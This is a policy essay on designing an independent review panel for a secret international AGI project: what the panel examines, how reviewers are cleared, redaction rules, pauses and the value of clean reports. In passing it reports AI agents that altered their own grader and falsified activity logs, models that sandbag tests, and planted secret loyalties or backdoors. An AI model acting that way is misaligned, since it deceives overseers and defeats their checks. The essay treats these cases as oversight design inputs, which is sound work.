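Illinois's SB 315 offers a way around this dependence on goodwill by requiring audits from 2028. A developer that must be audited can't respond to a bad audit by going without an auditor, as it could under its own policy or the White House accord. It might still look for a more lenient auditor, so much depends on who chooses the auditor. Requiring a review also doesn't guarantee access, as Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 shows. It requires a review every year but gives the reviewer no right to see any documents.

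## Designing a reviewer for a secret international AI project

A government can require a company by law to accept an audit. If several governments build AI together, no higher authority can require them to accept one, so they would have to provide for a reviewer in the agreement that creates the project.

### What the published proposals say about oversight

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can.) Staff would work in separate compartments on computers with no internet connection, and could go to prison for breaking their secrecy agreements. The proposal calls for "centralized, tightly controlled, and constant oversight of advanced AI models", meaning that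 the project would oversee its own models. Hausenloy and colleagues add that an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency "could be complementary", but do not say whether it would audit MAGIC itself.

*Taking control* (2023), which promotes the same plan, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI development. It also prescribes closed facilities, clearances and strict access rules. Voters could oversee such facilities only if someone told them what happened inside.

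The research group Forethought prefers to copy Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite communications system. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a neglected precedent because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also from Forethought, turns the idea into a draft treaty. The project would have nine founding members: the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves this out.

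Forethought wants a project "sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries". Those governments would sit on its board, so they would be overseeing a project they own and hope to profit from. They could check one another, but they might all prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

Other proposals assign some oversight to separate bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) pairs an American-led allied project with an international agency that would monitor national AI rules. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a joint research lab, an agency to "set standards and monitor implementation", and a way to settle disputes.

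Neither the MAGIC paper nor Forethought's draft treaty includes a cleared outsider who reads the project's files and reports to the public, though other proposals may. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, comes closest, but she was writing about a project run by the US government alone. She suggests a Special Inspector General with the technical skill to audit the project. Under existing law, the Defense Secretary sends Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and they become public within 60 days, without any material that would threaten national security. This would be a good start for an American project, but an American official could not reassure Japan or Germany that the United States was keeping its promises.

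None of the reviewers in the national, UN and company cases had to examine an AI system that several states owned together, so any design for a joint project's reviewer is an inference from those cases.

### What the reviewer would examine

A reviewer told only to check that the project was "safe" could easily produce a vague report. Four questions would cover most of what outsiders need to know: whether the project keeps to its agreed purpose, whether one state or faction controls the model, whether somebody has trained hidden loyalties into it, and whether staff reported safety tests truthfully.

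To check that the project kept to its purpose, the reviewer would compare what the treaty allows with what the computers did. The reviewer would need the list of approved training runs, the contracts with AI companies, logs showing who started each job, on how many chips and for how long, and records of who used the finished models and what for. Forethought's draft purpose includes "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology". Governments could disagree about which weapons are destabilising, so the treaty would also need a list of forbidden uses. Without that list, the stated purpose might limit the project as little as the standard list of purposes on British bulk warrants limits the intelligence agencies.

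Someone could hide a forbidden use by recording it as a permitted one, such as logging the training of a cyber weapon as a safety test, or by running it on unregistered computers. The AI itself might also falsify the logs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident altered the program that graded them and falsified records of their own activity. It recommends that a separate monitoring system, never the agent, write the log. The reviewer could also compare the logs with records that are harder to fake, such as a data centre's electricity use.

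Control of the model depends on who can access its weights. Forethought proposes encrypting them, if this is technically feasible, and giving each founding member a part. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founding members to agree. Leaders of every founding member could also shut down the data centres with "kill switches". The reviewer would need a record of every decryption and who approved it, the list of people with administrator access, and the board's votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", so the reviewer should also watch someone test the kill switches.

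These records could look perfect even after a theft, because a host government might copy the weights during a session that everyone had approved. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. The reviewer would also have to distinguish a takeover from the influence that the treaty permits, because the United States could properly win most votes. A faction might also be a few senior people with no government behind them. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends security that holds up even against senior executives, so the reviewer should see which systems the project's leaders have used and who granted them exceptions.

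A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance a particular person's or state's interests whenever it can. A backdoor is narrower, because it makes the model misbehave only in response to a specific trigger. Forethought's draft treaty says that constraints on the model's design should prevent it from being "loyal to any single country or any single person", so a secret loyalty would defeat one of the treaty's aims.

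Talking to a model is a poor way to find a hidden goal. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. This strongly suggests that a reviewer needs the weights, training data and training code, though it is only one experiment, and a state trying to avoid discovery might hide a goal better than the researchers did.

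A state could still remove the incriminating examples from the archive, show the reviewer a clean copy of the model, or train the loyalty into it after the review. The project could make this harder by recording a digital fingerprint of the model and its data at every stage. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The reviewer could then confirm that the model in use is the one the team examined, though matching codes would not show that the model was harmless.

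For safety tests, the reviewer needs the raw results of every test, including those that staff abandoned, and the pass mark they set beforehand. With only a final summary, the reviewer couldn't tell whether staff had repeated a test until the model passed. Drafts and internal messages matter too, since they may record doubts that the official version left out.

Staff could honestly report test results that are misleading. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that models can learn to recognise tests and deliberately perform badly in them, which hides dangerous abilities. A reviewer should therefore separate the claim that staff reported the results accurately from the claim that the model is safe. The evidence for the first claim will usually be much better.

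Written records alone would not be enough for any of these questions. In the Agent X case, some MI5 staff knew the truth, but IPCO accepted the official assurance. The secrecy agreements that Hausenloy and colleagues propose could make this problem worse, since a scientist might fear prison for speaking to a reviewer. The treaty should explicitly exempt such conversations. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a channel for dissent in which a representative speaks for the worried employee, who can stay anonymous. But in a small, compartmentalised team, colleagues may guess who made a complaint from its contents.

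### One person or a panel

A single reviewer can work quickly and takes full responsibility for every conclusion. Sharing secrets with one person is less risky than sharing them with five. But whenever a report favoured the reviewer's country, the other member states would wonder whether nationality had played a part. The UN Ombudsperson's office has struggled whenever its only decision-maker left. Hardly anybody has both a judge's experience of testing evidence and the ability to inspect a neural network.

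Members of a panel might defend their home governments and bargain over the text of a report until it contained nothing that anyone disliked.

A panel of five still seems the better choice, with no more than one member from any state. Each member should be able to publish a separate opinion, and a vacancy should not stop the others from reporting. The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board allowed separate opinions, but its quorum rule made it easy to stop the board from reporting.

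Hastings-Woodhouse describes a useful precedent for choosing them in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities and also has up to five members. The law requires its members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. Scientific academies in the member states could keep a similar list for AI, but deciding who belonged on it would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas also tended to see the risk differently, so requiring members to know this field would affect the panel's opinions as well as its competence.

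Forethought's draft treaty does not list choosing a reviewer as a major decision, so the United States could appoint the whole panel by itself. Appointment and dismissal should both require approval from two-thirds of the founding members, and the treaty should list the grounds for dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They wanted AI companies to pay evaluators through a pooled fund managed by an independent body. States could fund the reviewer the same way, paying several years in advance so that a government annoyed by one report could not cut the money for the next.

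### Who clears the reviewers

If each member state had to clear every reviewer, any state could veto a troublesome candidate without giving a reason. If each state cleared only its own candidate, the others would have to trust its vetting.

Allies could probably accept the second arrangement. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four founding members would have to join those arrangements or negotiate new ones. Each state could then vet its own candidate to a common standard, and the others could object within a fixed time if they had evidence of a security risk. A small group of judges from several member states could rule on the objection. The same judges should decide whether a state may withdraw a clearance, because otherwise a state could easily dismiss a reviewer by withdrawing theirs.

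Rivals are much less likely to accept this. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and China championing MAGIC together, but neither would readily clear the other's nationals to read its most valuable secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a hopeful precedent from 1987, when the Cold War superpowers admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites. But an inspector can see whether a missile is there without learning how to build one. A reviewer looking for a secret loyalty has to examine the weights and training data, which a rival would want to steal.

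Rivals might instead agree on reviewers from third countries, who could work in pairs inside the facility and take no files out. The MAGIC proposal suggested putting the facility somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which would make this easier. The pool of candidates would be small, and each side would suspect the other of secretly recruiting them. If the rivals refused even this, they could still let outsiders watch a kill-switch test or count the chips, but the public would have no independent check for hidden loyalties in the AI.

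A broad coalition has a similar problem. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that security may require keeping some member states out of the most advanced research. Those states would depend most on the reviewer, but their nationals would find it hardest to get clearance.

### Access by right or by consent

States would join more readily if they could decide case by case what to show the reviewer, as they do with the UN Ombudsperson. Officials could also exploit the limits of a written right of access, as Jonathan Hall warned.

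The Ombudsperson can rely on states agreeing to share evidence because a state that withholds it risks losing the sanction it wants. A state that had secretly copied an AI model would lose nothing by withholding the proof. The treaty should therefore give reviewers a right to everything the project creates, including model weights, logs, test results and staff messages. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her project's board the same access to data centres, information and people that on-site contractors have. This is a sensible standard for reviewers too, because it would let them search for themselves, which METR's team could not do at OpenAI.

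A member state might also contribute secrets from outside the project, such as intelligence about a rival's AI programme. Because of originator control, the reviewer would probably need that state's consent to see them. But the state should have to list each document and record any refusal to show it. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise propose that, in military AI, classification should apply to a record's content but "never to the existence of the record".

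The project could also discourage states from withholding records. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project to stop at several checkpoints, for instance before it trains a model or uses one internally, until its board accepts a written case that continuing is safe. If the reviewers had to confirm at each checkpoint that they had seen the required records, a state that hid a file would delay the whole project. That state's partners would then have a reason to press it to cooperate.

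### Who may delete text

Some secrecy would be justified even if every member state were honest. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that achieves the same results with a smaller AI model. Anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the project to vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. A reviewer's report could accidentally spread the same kind of knowledge.

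The answers to the four questions rarely need that much detail, though. Suppose the closed report contains this invented passage:

> On 3 March, two officials from State B started run 41 on the Halden cluster and logged it as a safety test. Over six days, without the board's approval, they trained the model to break into power-station controls, using the method in annex C.

An open version could say:

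> In March, officials from one member state used the project's computers to train an offensive cyber tool without the board's approval. They recorded the work as a safety test.

The open version would not help anyone build the tool, but it would tell the public that somebody broke the agreement and lied about it. State B would probably still want to delete it, citing national security.

The judges who settle clearance disputes could also settle disputes over what the reviewers may publish. If member states had the final say, each could protect itself, and might help a partner in return for the same favour later. Reviewers, for their part, might publish something without recognising its danger. A state would have, say, 21 days to object to a passage and explain the harm that publishing it would cause. The judge from that state should not take part in the decision. While the judges decide,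 the rest of the report should be published with the gap marked. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a useful condition, that anyone withholding information should have to state why and for how long.

No state should be able to delete the reviewers' short answer to each of the four questions, which could be "yes", "no" or "we could not establish this", or their list of the records they asked for and did not get. But publishing some answers immediately could be dangerous. If the world suddenly learned that one state had seized the model, a rival might panic and attack the data centres. If the reviewers had found an unrepaired security hole, a warning could attract thieves. The judges could therefore delay an answer for a short fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the governments dealt with the danger, but they should not be able to renew the delay indefinitely.

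### When the project ignores a warning

The American nuclear safety board has a right to enter the facilities it oversees, and the Energy Department must reply to its recommendations but does not have to accept them. This keeps the board out of management, but it also means the department can meet its obligation by refusing in writing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors at AI companies to have the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. They argue that an evaluator who can only publish has too little power, since a company's decision may have taken effect by the time anybody reads the report. They concede that supervisors don't always use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed.

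There are good reasons not to give the reviewer of a joint project the power to stop training runs. A reviewer who allowed a run to go ahead would later have to judge a decision that was partly their own. States would also fight harder over appointments, and the project could lose its lead over a rival if the reviewer stopped a run by mistake.

It would be better if some warnings paused work until the board voted to resume it. The project would have to answer any warning in writing within two weeks. If the panel reported an unauthorised copy of the model, a hidden loyalty or false test results, the next training run or deployment would pause automatically. The board could restart it only with two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members, and would have to publish the result of the vote.

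Whether the project stops or continues by default matters a great deal under Forethought's voting rules, because the United States has 52% of the votes. It could block a stop alone if the board needed two-thirds to stop the project, but it would have to persuade others if the board needed two-thirds to continue. The UN Ombudsperson's recommendations for removal get much of their force from a similar default. The United States might refuse to join if continuing required two-thirds, because it would give up some control over the project, although Forethought's plan already asks it to share control of major decisions.

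### Reports that arrive in time

An annual report would be far too slow. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this delay to show how long it can take to recognise a problem, even with full access. A reviewer who arrived the following spring could only have reported what had already happened.

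*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes quarterly audits, rapid reviews after particular events and continuous auditing among the alternatives. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

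The panel would need permanent staff at the project who receive all these reports when the project's leaders do. They could warn governments confidentially within hours. But people who work beside a team every day may come to share its assumptions. The panel could reduce this risk by rotating staff and having colleagues elsewhere check their findings.

The panel should publish its reports on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. If it published one after each new model, rivals could work out how fast the project was moving. But a fixed schedule allows the project to train and use a model before the public hears about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They call unfinished checks that carry over into the next system "review debt". A secret project might have to round these figures or give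 only the ratio, but readers could still see whether the reviewers were falling behind.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the panel reports that it found no serious breach. How much this should reassure a reader depends on three numbers:

- p is the chance of a serious breach that the reader assumed before the report.
- d is the chance that the reviewers find a breach if there is one.
- q is the chance that a breach they find appears in the published report.

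If the reviewers never raise a false alarm, the chance of a breach after a clean report is:

p(1 − dq) / (p(1 − dq) + 1 − p)

If p is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 imaginary projects have committed a serious breach. If d is 0.8, the reviewers find 80 of these breaches, and if q is 0.9, they publish 72. The other 28 guilty projects get a clean report, as do all 900 innocent ones, so 28 of the 928 clean reports (3.0%) are wrong.

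The inputs here are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured d or q for any existing reviewer.

| Access | Publication | d | q | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.0% |
| Good | Poor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.3% |
| Poor | Good | 0.3 | 0.9 | 7.5% |
| Poor | Poor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.6% |

With poor access and poor publication, a clean report is almost worthless, since it lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.6%. Even a perfect right to publish could not make up for poor access, because with d at 0.3 and q at 1 the chance would still be 7.2%. A more suspicious reader, who started at 30%, would end at 10.7% with the best reviewer in the table and 26.7% with the worst.

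The value of d will differ between questions. Reviewers may be quite likely to notice a large unapproved training run and much less likely to notice a loyalty that an intelligence agency has carefully hidden. A single clean verdict on the whole project would hide this difference, which is another reason to answer the four questions separately.

The formula also assumes that a report with a suppressed finding looks clean. If the report has a marked gap, or an answer is missing on its due date, readers know that something may be wrong. The rule against deleting the short answers would therefore make the remaining clean reports more reliable, even if a state sometimes broke it.

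A second clean report would add almost nothing if a state deceived the reviewer in the same way both times, for example by hiding its copy of the model on unregistered computers. The chance of a breach would then stay close to the 3% left after the first report. If the second review's chance of missing a breach were independent of the first's, two clean reports from the best reviewer in the table would lower the chance of a breach from 10% to 0.9%.
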